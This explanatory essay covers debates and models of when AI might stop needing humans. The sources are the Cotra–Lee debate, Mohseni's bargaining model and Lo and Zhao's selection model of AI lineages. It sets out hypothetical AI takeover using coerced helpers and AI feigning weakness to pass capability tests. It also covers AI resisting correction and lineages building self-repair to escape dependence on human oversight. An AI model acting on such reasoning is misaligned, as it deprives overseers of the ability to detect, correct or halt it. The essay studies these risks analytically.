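Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Asterisk, 2026), puts the chance of such a population within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

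Lee bases much of his caution on robots he has already written about. Six years earlier, he watched small delivery robots carry lunch around a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a lot, but the robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no great technical breakthrough. Lee suspects that repairs, human help and thin profits slowed their spread. Self-driving cars also took years longer than their early success suggested.

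### Robot hands and repairs

Both agree that today's humanoid robots are not very useful, but they disagree about why. Cotra thinks the main problem is probably the AI that controls the robots. If she is right, better AI could make many existing robots useful without new hardware.

Lee thinks robot bodies are also far from good enough, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right amount of force. Robots can dance fairly easily but have trouble picking something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that robot hands might combine pressure sensors with infrared ones, much as self-driving cars make up for imperfect cameras with laser and radar sensors. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots could do most jobs even with poor hands, perhaps after people had fitted machines with bigger knobs.

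His other objection, about durability, is harder to answer. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. A robot that had to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor would not be worth buying, however clever it was.

Current figures give each of them some support. Robot makers produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and production had been doubling every six months (Denain and Rivière, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a 2026 report from the research group Epoch AI). The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026 (Eastmoney, *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*, 2026). Counts differ widely. For the first half of the year, Counterpoint counted about 22,000 shipments worldwide, while a Chinese industry alliance counted more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments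 Surge in China*, 2026).

Most of these robots are not replacing workers in the AI supply chain. Robots serving the public in parks, shops and similar places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. Alex Zhou, founder of the robot company LinkerBot, estimates that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids last year but only a few thousand are actually working, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). AgiBot, the largest maker, says long-term maintenance is an entirely separate challenge from building a working prototype (Global Times, 2026, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*).

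Better robots could lead to much faster production. If demand surges at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. One obstacle is the supply of reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Another is labour. Reaching 10 million a year would take about 40,000 construction workers and between 40,000 and 120,000 factory staff, so AI would temporarily need more people to build the robots that would later reduce its need for them.

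Lee thinks a replacement for human workers might take 100 million to a billion robots. How many the factories could keep in service depends on how long each one lasts:

robots in service = robots made per year × years each one lasts

Factories making 10 million robots a year could sustain a fleet of 100 million if each robot lasted ten years, but only 10 million if each lasted one. Durability therefore matters as much as production, and shipment figures don't measure it.

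Some economists' estimates support Cotra less than they seem to. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. The underlying calculation, in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses data on what American industries buy from one another, so it includes each factory's suppliers. But it assumes that machines already do all the work. It estimates how fast such an economy could grow, whereas Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about when it could begin.

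### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. This knowledge is hard to write down or to teach in another country. Industry observers quoted by TrendForce see a similar obstacle to Tesla's plan to make its own chips, because advanced chipmaking takes long experience as well as equipment and capital.

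Cotra replies that companies could train AI on the work of these specialists, since automating it would be profitable. She adds that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the missing knowledge itself by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and learning from its mistakes.

Lee wasn't sure how profitable automating the remaining work in chip factories would be, because they have already automated most routine tasks and might not run much faster without their staff. Cotra answered that the larger gain would come from building more factories, because AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make. TSMC's plans fit both views. It is building 25 plants this year because demand exceeds supply, according to IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year*, so it has good reason to automate scarce skills. But it is also setting up a training base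 for engineers, so it still expects to need them.

Collier added that chip factories may attract plenty of investment in automation, but they rely on thousands of suppliers with less reason to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this problem. She thinks robots will learn physical work in a similar way to language models, which learned to write code, compose essays and answer history questions at around the same time because developers trained them on a very broad range of text.

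Lee expects specialized machines to remain cheaper for most jobs. A robot bolted to the floor might do 99% of a task while a person carries the parts to it. The person would be far more productive, but the factory would still depend on people.

### Skipping the robots

Cotra thinks AI might not have to match the human hand, because it could develop a different technology first. Highly intelligent systems in a data centre might direct people and robots in laboratory research, which could eventually produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In her January essay, she imagines AI one day running inside microscopic, bacteria-like machines that would reproduce within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

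Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it might take decades. He compares the problem to building a mechanical bird. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere near making a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. Self-healing materials might be equally far off.

This disagreement is mostly about how quickly an AI much more intelligent than people could invent something radically new, so data on humanoid robots can't settle it. If Cotra is right, AI's dependence on people could end with few of the warning signs that she and Lee would look for in factories.

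### Directing people through an earpiece

AI systems could need far fewer people long before they could do without people entirely. Cotra describes a weaker milestone in which a thousand people do unskilled physical work, wearing cameras and earpieces so that an AI can direct them. The AI would supply the expertise, so it would no longer need trained chip engineers.

Lee agreed that an AI could run a society this way at least a decade before robots could do everything cost-effectively, though he hoped people wouldn't put up with it. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people, rather than the thousands Cotra suggested. Cotra explained that those thousands would work alongside millions of robots and do only the remaining tasks. Lee replied that those tasks are too widely scattered, since someone has to be at the mine in Chile when the robot gets stuck, and someone else has to climb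 a telephone pole in another country. He wasn't sure whether the total would be millions, tens of millions or more, but he was confident it would be more than a few thousand.

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the current AI population. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on automated production, argues that AI systems will probably direct human workers before factories are fully automated, because this requires only better thinking and no better robots. The essay says this could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. If all of that increase came from making each worker more productive, 3 million people could do the work of 30 million, which is still 3,000 times as many people as the thousand in Cotra's milestone.

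### Some people's labour and everyone's consent

If AI needed 80 million people, that would be about 1% of humanity. The total might be higher, since those workers rely on farmers, doctors and teachers. But an AI that needed Chilean miners and German lens makers would not necessarily need the people who use a free assistant. Their attention is worth money only as long as advertisers will pay for it and suppliers will accept that money. So even if AI needs people, that need may protect only a few of them.

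Needing people's labour is different from needing their consent. A technician who replaces a broken server helps to keep an AI running, but the operator or a court decides whether it should run. An AI might get the labour it needs by threatening people, or by paying them through a company whose staff don't know whom they work for. Cotra warns that once the number of people needed falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing helpers could be enough for an AI takeover.

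By striking, workers can make production depend on their consent. But a strike is effective only if the employer can't easily replace the strikers, which gives employers a reason to automate. The headline of TechNews' *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子，三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (2026) presents Samsung's plan for factories without workers as a way to end the leverage that unions get from strikes. If the plan succeeds, some control over production will shift from Samsung's workers to its managers. An AI would gain from this shift only if it could also escape the managers' control.

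### Still useful after self-sufficiency

Even a self-sufficient AI population might lose a lot without people. Planned Obsolescence divides the later stages of automation into three milestones. An industry reaches adequacy when machines can produce anything without people, however slowly. It reaches parity when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would increase output.

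Suppose people and AI together make 10 million chips a year, and AI alone could make 100,000. AI has reached adequacy, but it would lose 99% of its output without people. If AI could make 9 million chips alone, it would lose only 10%. People would still be useful, but AI would have much less to lose by fighting them instead of trading with them. At supremacy, it would lose nothing, because people's work would be worth less than the food they need to stay alive.

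Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy and might reach supremacy about three years later. AI production would follow as companies built enough robots and installed AI in enough places. Her milestones measure only what people contribute to output, so they leave out the harm people could do to an AI that attacked them.

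## Who sets the terms when one side needs the other less

An AI population that could make 9 million chips a year alone and 10 million with people's help would never give people more than a million chips' worth in return each year. People might settle for much less if refusing would leave them worse off. Mohseni's model describes how the terms of this bargain change as an AI comes to need people less.

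### How a voluntary deal can leave people worse off

Suppose each family in a village earns $10,000 a year by fishing in a lake. A company builds a factory on the shore and offers each family a job at $6,000 a year. The factory will use up much of the lake's water whether they accept or not, so a family that refuses will earn $4,000 from fishing. The villagers take the jobs, and the company makes more money than it would without them. Nobody has fought, and both sides prefer the deal to no deal, but each family earns $4,000 a year less than if the company had never come.

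The $10,000 is each family's no-interaction baseline, or how well off it would be if the company did not exist. The $4,000 is its disagreement point, or how well off it would be if bargaining failed. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, because either side can refuse anything worse. Biologists judge mutualism against the no-interaction baseline, so the villagers' relationship with the company isn't a mutualism, even though it is peaceful and voluntary.

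Mohseni applies the same test to people and AI. People's baseline is how well off they were before AI. Their disagreement point may be lower, because an AI that failed to reach a deal might fight them or outbid them for land and energy. The AI's baseline is what it could achieve with all the resources and no people, even though it would never have existed if people hadn't built it.

### The quantities in the model

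In the model, people and AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People's payoff, a number for how well off they are, is

1 − e^(−sx)

where x is their share of the resources and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Each extra bit of resources adds less to the payoff than the last. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their baseline is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. If AI makes resources four times as productive, people can reach 0.632 again with a quarter of them, because 4 × 0.25 = 1.

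| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| x_h | The share of resources people need to be as well off as before AI | 0.25 |
| x̄ | The share that keeps people working and their institutions running | 0.1 |
| θ | The AI's independence, or the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without people | 0 to 1 |
| κ | The AI's capability, or how much it achieves with each unit of resources | 10 or 100 |
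| α | The AI's alignment, or the weight it gives to people's payoff instead of its own goal | 0 to 1 |
| γ | The cost people can impose on the AI if bargaining fails, as a fraction of the most it could produce | 0 unless stated |
| δ | The fraction of their old payoff that people lose if bargaining fails | 0.5 unless stated |

Alignment here means only how much an AI cares about people's payoff, which is measured by α. An AI with an α of 0 gives people resources only to get something back or to avoid a loss, though it isn't hostile to them. If α is 1, the AI cares about nothing except people's payoff.

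### Deals that benefit both sides

A half-independent AI with an α of 0 and a κ of 10 could take all the resources, do without people and produce 5. If it instead gives people 30% of the resources, they keep working and it produces 7. People's payoff is then 0.70, so both sides are above their baselines.

An AI that is 80% independent can produce 8 alone, compared with 10 when it works with people. It won't give people the 25% they need, because that would leave it with only 7.5. It might offer them 15%, which would leave it with 8.5 and give them a payoff of 0.45. That is less than the 0.632 they had before AI, but they would do better to accept it if failed bargaining would halve their old payoff to 0.32.

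In general, an AI that doesn't care about people gains from a deal only if the deal gives them less than 1 − θ, the share of its output that depends on them. People gain only if they get more than x_h. If x_h is 0.25, both can gain only when θ is below 0.75. This condition doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, because greater capability raises what it can produce alone and with people in the same proportion. An AI that became ten times as capable but depended on people just as much could still make the same deals.

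### Bargaining power

Even when a deal would benefit both sides, they may not reach it. Mohseni uses John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, in which the two sides choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains, each measured against what that side would get without a deal. The gain of the side with more bargaining power counts for more. Bargaining power here stands for advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to stick to a demand.

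For a half-independent AI that doesn't care about people, Mohseni's formula gives these results.

| AI's share of the bargaining power | People's share of the resources | People's payoff (0.632 before AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 26% | 0.65 |
| Three quarters | 18% | 0.52 |
| Nearly all | 10% | 0.33 |

In the last row, the AI gives people just enough to keep them working. Their payoff of 0.33 depends on how much they would lose if bargaining failed. If they would lose less than about 48% of their old payoff, they could refuse such a low offer. If they would lose only 20%, for example, they would get about 0.51, still less than they had before AI.

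So people can fall below their baseline while an AI still depends heavily on them. In one scenario, Mohseni lets the AI's independence and bargaining power rise together, along with people's losses if bargaining fails. People drop below their baseline when the AI is only about 34% independent, although deals that benefit both sides remain possible until it is 67% independent. Mohseni also tried 16,384 combinations of the model's quantities. Both sides could have gained in 62% of them, but an AI that didn't care about people reached such a deal in only 37%. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't estimates of how likely each outcome is.

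Competition between AI systems would help people for a time. If several AIs bid for people's help, people could get up to 1 − θ of the resources. If the AIs were half independent of people, that would be half, for a payoff of 0.86. If they were 90% independent, they would bid at most 10%, and people's payoff would return to 0.33. But copies of one model might bargain together instead of competing.

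### Leverage without usefulness

People could also get better terms by making a breakdown more damaging to the AI, for example by threatening to destroy its data centres. In the model, γ is the damage they could do. If a fully independent AI doesn't care about people, they can stay above their baseline only if γ is larger than x_h. In the example, they would need to be able to destroy more than a quarter of what the AI could produce.

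Suppose people could always destroy 3 units of output. When κ is 10, that is 30% of the AI's maximum output, which is enough to make the AI give up a quarter of its resources to avoid the loss. When κ is 100, the same threat is only 3% of the maximum, and the AI would rather lose the 3 units. Mohseni assumes that the damage people can do won't grow as fast as the AI does. That might be wrong if growth also gave the AI more to lose, such as a larger network of power lines.

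An AI that shares resources only because people threaten it would do better if people didn't exist, so this isn't mutualism either. Being threatened also gives the AI a reason to look for ways to remove the threat.

### How much an independent AI would have to care

Once an AI is fully independent and people can't impose costs on it, only its alignment can keep them above their baseline. The alignment required is at least

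κx_h / (κx_h + 0.632)

When κ is 10, leaving people a quarter of the resources reduces the AI's output by 2.5 units and gives people a payoff of 0.632. An AI with an α of 0.80 gives its own loss a weight of 0.20 and people's payoff a weight of 0.80. With those weights, the loss and the payoff are about equal, so 0.80 is the least alignment that could be enough. When κ is 100, leaving people the same quarter reduces output by 25 units, and α has to be at least 0.975. If the AI also has nearly all the bargaining power, these minimums rise to 0.87 and 0.985.

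These numbers mean little outside the model, because α depends on the units used to measure the two payoffs. If people's welfare ran from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, the 0.975 would become 0.28, although nothing about the AI or the people had changed. In any units, though, the required alignment gets ever closer to 1 as long as x_h stays the same and κ keeps growing. Mohseni draws only this conclusion from the numbers.

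Some very unequal partnerships in nature last, but Mohseni argues that this is because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. They therefore might not show that people could keep a partnership with an AI that didn't care about them. Nearly all complex cells, for instance, still contain mitochondria, the descendants of bacteria that now supply them with energy. But *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondrion after it acquired another way to do an essential job the mitochondrion had done. People keep domestic animals and control their reproduction, but anyone who hopes for a partnership with AI presumably wants better terms than those animals have.

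### Who owns the thing an AI can't do without

So far people have bargained as one party, although an AI might need only a few of them.

Even those few may not get good terms. Suppose ten towns have identical quartz mines and the AI needs quartz from only one of them. Each town would have a payoff of 0.3 without a deal (its disagreement point) and wants 0.7 for its quartz. But another town can offer to take 0.6, and a third 0.5, until the price falls to 0.3, however vital the quartz is. Mohseni proves that identical suppliers in this position all end up at their disagreement points. The towns could avoid this by selling together, which is one of Emerson's remedies for a weaker party. They would also do better if the AI needed all ten mines, because then it couldn't replace a town that refused.

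The few people with something irreplaceable can therefore do well while others do badly. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls an essential input, such as chips. This group stays above its baseline without any alignment until the AI is 92% independent. To stay above their baseline, everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 when the AI is half independent and 0.96 when it is 90% independent.

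The gap in that example comes partly from Mohseni's assumptions that the other 95% have less bargaining power and would lose much more if bargaining failed. With the small group's values for both, they would need no alignment at all when the AI is half independent. Still, it is reasonable to expect people whom an AI can easily replace to have a weak bargaining position. Mohseni compares them to citizens of states that depend little on their taxes. Such states tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

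This matters for proposals to control AI by controlling chips and data centres. Whoever controls them will have leverage over AI, but may not use that leverage for anyone else's benefit. If AI remains a tool, the same people may even own both the chips and the AI.

### Why an AI's promise might not help

People could try to get a good deal now and make it permanent. But an AI that is growing stronger will be able to demand better terms later, and people know this when it promises to keep the deal.

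In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon used this problem to explain preventive wars, in which a country attacks a rival before the rival grows too strong. He argued that the declining country may fight because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack. In 1914, for example, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody would have believed the promise, because a stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy there and Austria would have had to accept it. Fearon doubted that this worry alone caused the First World War, but thought it made Germany more willing to risk war.

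*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a more general condition, under which bargaining breaks down if power shifts by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. Suppose people and an AI share resources worth 1 each year, and a fight would permanently destroy a fifth of them and give the winner the rest. The AI has a 10% chance of winning this year and a 50% chance from next year on. The two sides could calculate as follows.

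- If people fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72 a year.
- If they wait, the AI will be able to insist on at least 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40 a year, which leaves people with no more than 0.60.
- If people kept 0.80 a year forever and the AI took 0.20, both would do better than by fighting now, since the AI could expect only 0.08 from a fight this year.

The third arrangement would avoid a fight, but the AI can't be trusted to accept 0.20 next year when it could get 0.40. If people care about later years nearly as much as about this one, they will fight now. With these losses from fighting, any sudden rise of more than 25 percentage points in the AI's chance of winning would have the same effect.

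With AI, people are the weaker side, and they could halt development instead of starting a war. Mohseni models this as a choice between keeping today's AI on today's terms and letting it become more capable and independent. People halt if they expect the later deal to be worse for them than the present one. A halt may hurt both sides, because a more capable AI could have made both better off if it could promise people a large enough share.

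Moderate alignment doesn't necessarily prevent halts that hurt both sides. In one example, Mohseni calculated the outcome for many combinations of later independence and bargaining power. These halts occurred in 65% of the cases when alignment (α) was 0, and in 86% when it was 0.8. The more aligned AI gave people a better deal at first, so they had more to lose by letting it continue. The halts disappeared only once α was above about 0.995.

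The side that is growing stronger can sometimes reassure the other by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, and sometimes did. An AI might similarly leave people in charge of its electricity supply, but this would reassure them only if it couldn't later build another supply without their noticing.

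### Knowing when to halt

Another qualification to the theory is that war may require some uncertainty about how power is changing. Political scientists Debs and Monteiro argue this from their study of countries that gain power by investing in weapons, as described in Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*. If a rival can fully observe the investment, it can threaten to attack before the weapons are ready, and the investment is no longer worth making.

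People might likewise prevent AI from becoming independent on bad terms if they could see it happening. New chip factories and robot fleets are hard to hide, but a model's abilities are much easier to hide. Mohseni considers a case where people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, but let apparently weak ones continue because highly capable AIs are rare enough. Suppose continuing is worth 100 to a capable AI and tests would catch it pretending 30% of the time. It then gains by pretending to be weak if it gives up less than 70 to do so. An AI that cares about people would have the same reason to pretend, so catching an AI pretending wouldn't reveal whether it was misaligned.

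Even with perfect tests, somebody would have to act on the results. In the model, humanity makes a single decision to halt or continue, but in reality companies and governments decide separately. A company that stops could lose its customers to one that doesn't, and the people who gain from continuing may not be the ones who would suffer later. The theory is therefore better at explaining why people might want to halt early than at predicting that they will.

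### Premises that Mohseni assumes

Mohseni assumes that as AI grows more capable, both of people's sources of leverage will shrink, AI will bargain more successfully, and people will lose more if bargaining fails. The paper gives reasons to expect these changes, but its theorems don't prove any of them. Cotra and Lee are disagreeing about one of these assumptions when they disagree over whether independence is about ten years away or fifty.

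The claim that an independent AI has to be almost perfectly aligned also assumes that its goals are insatiable. The claim holds only if, as the AI grows more capable, an extra unit of resources keeps becoming more valuable to it relative to what people could do with that unit.

The choice of Nash's solution matters less. Mohseni tried two other standard ways of dividing the gains, and when AI was more than 80% independent, the typical alignment required was still about 0.96 or 0.97.

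### If growth makes people cheap to keep

A common objection is that AI could make the world so rich that supporting people would take almost none of its wealth. Eliezer Yudkowsky estimates that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, which makes the share people need look very small. Mohseni agrees that growth makes people easier to satisfy, but replies that this doesn't give an indifferent AI any reason to support them.

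That is correct for an AI that doesn't care about people at all, since it wouldn't give up even a tiny amount of resources for them. The objection is much stronger against the claim that an AI has to be almost perfectly aligned. In the example, the minimum alignment rose from 0.80 to 0.975 when κ rose from 10 to 100. If resources in human hands also became ten times as productive, people would need only 2.5% of the resources instead of 25%, and the minimum would stay at 0.80. If resources in human hands became a hundred times as productive, the minimum would fall to 0.28.

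Mohseni concedes this and says the result depends on whether people's needs shrink as fast as the AI's uses for resources grow. People need food, land and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only so far, while an AI with an open-ended goal can always use more. So growth could make a modest amount of care enough for a long time, but it can't replace care altogether.

### If an independent AI leaves people alone

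An AI that didn't need people might have no reason to bother them. Mohseni accepts that if such an AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything of theirs, people would lose nothing when bargaining failed. Mutualism would still end, since the two sides would no longer gain from each other, but people would be no worse off than before AI.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing power. Employers pay a worker no more than the cost of the computing power that could replace them, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero. But total wages never fall below their level before AI, because if they did, people could set up a zone without AI and work there as they used to.

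The zone illustrates how the two models differ. Restrepo's workers can always return to their old lives, so their disagreement point is as good as their baseline. Mohseni's people may not be able to return, because the AI may have taken some of what they used to live on. Restrepo points out that the argument for higher wages fails if production also depends on other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them.

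The economics writer Noah Smith, who is mostly optimistic, sees the same danger in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. If AI's owners can turn energy into more AI, they might bid up the price of energy until ordinary people can't afford fuel or food. Smith compares this to agribusiness using most of the Colorado River's water, which has sometimes left nearby households short. He thinks governments would probably step in, and recommends limiting the land and energy that data centres can use. He adds that chips are expensive to make for reasons other than energy. The cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years, so a shortage of chips might restrain AI before a shortage of energy hurt people.

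Competition for resources doesn't harm everyone, however. A farmer who owns land gets richer when an AI company wants to buy it, while a tenant who rents the farm next door may have to leave. Restrepo expects people's income from wages, land and other scarce resources to rise overall, because people own those resources. This answers Mohseni's objection for owners as a group, as long as their property rights hold. It does little for people who own nothing, and it leaves open who would protect property from an AI strong enough to ignore the law.

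### If an AI can have enough

An AI's goals might be satiable, so that beyond some point more resources would be worth little to it. A system built to run one city's trains, for example, would have little use for resources the trains don't need. Mohseni tested this by repeating the calculations with goals whose value doesn't grow with capability. Near-perfect alignment, which Mohseni defines as an α of at least 0.9, was necessary in 42% of the combinations when the goal's value grew with capability, and in none when it didn't. For highly independent AIs with strong bargaining positions, the typical α required fell from 0.98 to 0.51.

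This large concession means the paper's most alarming number depends on a claim about AI's goals that nobody has established. Developers have some influence over those goals, although Mohseni also argues that AI variants that keep more resources will spread unless something holds them back.

Mohseni's remaining reply is that people want more than food and shelter. They may also want to be able to correct an AI that makes mistakes, and even an AI with modest goals has a reason to resist a correction that would stop it achieving them. Suppose people care about control as much as about consumption, and the AI has nearly all the bargaining power and expects to achieve its goal fully. The AI would then accept a 10% chance of being corrected only if its α were at least 0.17, and a 50% chance only if its α were at least 0.5. So if the AI is free to refuse, better oversight requires a more aligned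 AI.

The reply is sound but changes the subject somewhat. Barnett argued that an AI with limited wants could keep people well fed and comfortable with few resources, and Mohseni agrees. Whether that would leave people better off depends on how much they value being in charge. The calculation assumes they value it so much that no amount of extra consumption could make up for losing it completely. Many people probably feel that way, but someone who would happily give up control for a long and comfortable life could reject the conclusion.

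### If people always find new work

An AI might always depend on people, because new jobs might keep appearing. Noahpinion points out that nobody worked in digital media marketing in 1950, and that the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974 despite decades of automation. Mohseni grants that this could happen. The model would still apply, but θ would stay below 1.

That may not be enough. Smith gives the example of computing power that could produce $1,000 an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces only $200. It makes sense for the computer to do the engineering and the human to see the patient, so the human keeps a job. But together they produce $2,200, and the computer could produce $2,000 without the human. If the whole economy were like this, AI would be about 91% independent and would gain nothing by giving people more than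 9% of the resources, which is less than the 25% people need in the worked example.

Smith's optimism is easier to defend if people own the AI, as he assumes, because they would then receive its profits as well as their wages. One of his worries is that AI might one day demand to own itself.

Restrepo is more pessimistic about how far new jobs would help. He distinguishes work that is essential to economic growth, such as producing energy, from work that isn't, such as hospitality or literature. In his model, AI eventually does at least part of all the essential work. People may keep some of the other work to themselves, but only because it pays too little to be worth automating. He assumes from the start that AI can learn to do every valuable job, so his model isn't evidence against the view that endless new tasks will protect human workers. People who hold that view reject his assumption.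 Their best evidence is that earlier machines created new jobs, but only people could learn to do those jobs.

New jobs protect people from an AI only if the AI, or someone it depends on, needs the work. Parents might always prefer a human to look after their children, and audiences might always prefer human musicians. Those jobs could last for centuries and pay well, but a self-sufficient AI would lose nothing if everyone doing them went on strike.

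## Whether competition among AI systems favours those that help people

Bargaining makes sense only for an AI that prefers some outcomes to others, but selection can act on systems that have no preferences. If people mostly copied the systems that helped them, helpful behaviour would become more common without any AI planning it.

### How AI systems multiply

Natural selection can act on anything that is copied, as long as copies inherit their originals' differences and some of those differences lead to more copies. A company copies a model by running it on more machines. Outsiders copy it by downloading its weights or by distillation, which means training another model to imitate its answers. Differences come from new training data, changed training methods and users' instructions. A model dies out when its owner withdraws it and nobody else keeps a copy.

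Traits can also pass between models that share no weights. Sydney was a persona, or character played by a model, that appeared by accident in Microsoft's Bing search engine and became famous for its unusual relationship with people. Milička and Bednářová (2026) report in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* that Sydney's writings and other material about it then got into the training data of later models. They had twelve models from five companies write about people and AI, in some cases after telling them only "You are Sydney". Sydney could spread in this way without being useful, as long as people found it worth writing about.

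Lo and Zhao measure the size of a lineage by the computing power it occupies. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes between three months and a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation. Agent A, the freelance agent that would copy itself whenever it had $150, might produce a new generation in only days.

### Why helping everyone gives no edge

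Suppose ten lineages start at the same size and one of them spends a tenth of its income on a public health service. People live longer and build more data centres, which benefits all ten lineages equally. But the lineage that pays for it has 10% less to spend on growth in each cycle. After 20 cycles it is 12% as large as each of its rivals, even if all ten are larger than they would have been without the health service.

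The result is the same if every lineage depends completely on people. A lineage that needs people can leave caring for them to its rivals, although Butler expected machines to be kind to the people they needed. Competition favours helping people only if the helper gets something that its rivals don't.

AI companies already charge for most of the help they provide, so an assistant that repairs a spreadsheet for a fee grows faster by helping. The difficult case is help that slows a lineage's growth overall, such as refusing a profitable job from a fraudster. Lo and Zhao call a system "aligned" when it gives up some growth to provide a service to people, whatever its goals are. "Helpful" is a less misleading word for this, because "aligned" suggests good motives.

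### Repair after a shared failure

Copies of the same model share weights and often data centres, so a fault in the weights, a power shortage or an official shutdown can stop all of them at once. People then decide which copies to restore. If they prefer the ones that helped them, a lineage that helps people grows more slowly between failures but recovers better after one.

For example, suppose that a failure occurs in one cycle out of 50 and that helping reduces a copy's growth by a tenth. People restore every copy that helped and no others, and the lineage can't repair itself. The table shows the sizes of five lineages after 49 normal cycles and one failure, compared with a lineage that never helped and never failed.

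| Share of copies that help | Size before the failure | Copies that people restore | Size after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | None | 0% |
| 10% | 61% | 10% | 6.1% |
| 20% | 37% | 20% | 7.4% |
| 50% | 8.1% | 50% | 4.1% |
| All | 0.6% | All | 0.6% |

A lineage does best when a fifth of its copies help people, because it loses only 2% of its growth in each normal cycle and still has something left to rebuild from after a failure. A lineage that never helps grows fastest but disappears at the first failure, while one that always helps survives the failure intact but is tiny by then.

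### How accurately people have to choose

In practice, people will sometimes restore the wrong copies. In Lo and Zhao's model, s is the chance that they restore a helpful copy after a failure, and 1 − s is the chance that they restore an unhelpful one. At s = 0.5 they are choosing at random. The difference between the two chances is r = 2s − 1. If people don't reward helpful copies in normal times, selection favours this share of helpful behaviour:

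p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

Here p is the chance of a failure in each cycle, and c is the fraction of growth that a copy gives up by helping. h_H is the value to a copy of repair by people, and h_A is the value of the lineage's repair of itself. If the result is negative, selection favours copies that give no help.

The first term, p/c, is the value of helping as insurance. The second is subtracted because people sometimes restore unhelpful copies by mistake, and those copies then benefit from the insurance without helping. The third is subtracted because copies that can repair themselves need the insurance less. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.1, as in the example above, the formula gives these shares.

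| People's accuracy (s) | No self-repair | Self-repair worth 5% of human repair | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 0% |
| 95% | 15% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| 90% | 8% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even without self-repair, selection favours helping people only if they choose with more than about 85.5% accuracy. If they choose with perfect accuracy, selection stops favouring any help once self-repair is worth about a fifth as much as human repair. So an AI lineage could get most of its repairs from people and still gain nothing by helping them.

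If engineers halved the failure rate to 1%, the largest possible share would also fall, from 20% to 10%, because a system that seldom breaks down depends less on others being willing to repair it.

These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured s for real AI systems and the upper limit of p/c depends partly on how long a cycle lasts. The model also assumes that each copy helps or doesn't help independently of the others, which is a serious problem because copies of one model often behave alike. If all the copies in a lineage did the same thing in each cycle, the lineage couldn't protect itself by having only some of them help, and it would do best by always helping or never helping. At the same failure rate and cost, and with no self-repair, always helping would be better only if people chose with more than about 99.4% accuracy.

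### Rewards in ordinary times

People can make helping pay much sooner by rewarding it between failures, for example with money, data or hardware. Let B be the reward, as a fraction of a copy's normal growth. Selection then favours helping every time if

rB ≥ c

With 90% accuracy, r is 0.8, so a reward worth 12.5% of normal growth is enough to offset a 10% loss of growth from helping. The same accuracy produced only 8% helpful behaviour when people did nothing except make repairs. The reward result is the most hopeful in the paper, and it roughly describes a good market. Customers who can tell which assistant serves them better, and pay it accordingly, can influence which one spreads without waiting for a disaster.

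But people reward what they notice and like. The users who campaigned for GPT-4o's return knew which model they wanted, but lawsuits later blamed that model for serious harm. Knowing which model they like does not give people the accuracy the formula requires.

### How the advantage can disappear

Selection can also favour lineages that learn to do without human repair. Suppose people choose perfectly and restore one copy for every copy that helped. A lineage could instead put the same tenth of its growth into backup servers and repair robots. If this restored more than one copy, it would outgrow the helpful lineages. Lo and Zhao find that helping falls to zero as soon as self-repair becomes the better use of growth.

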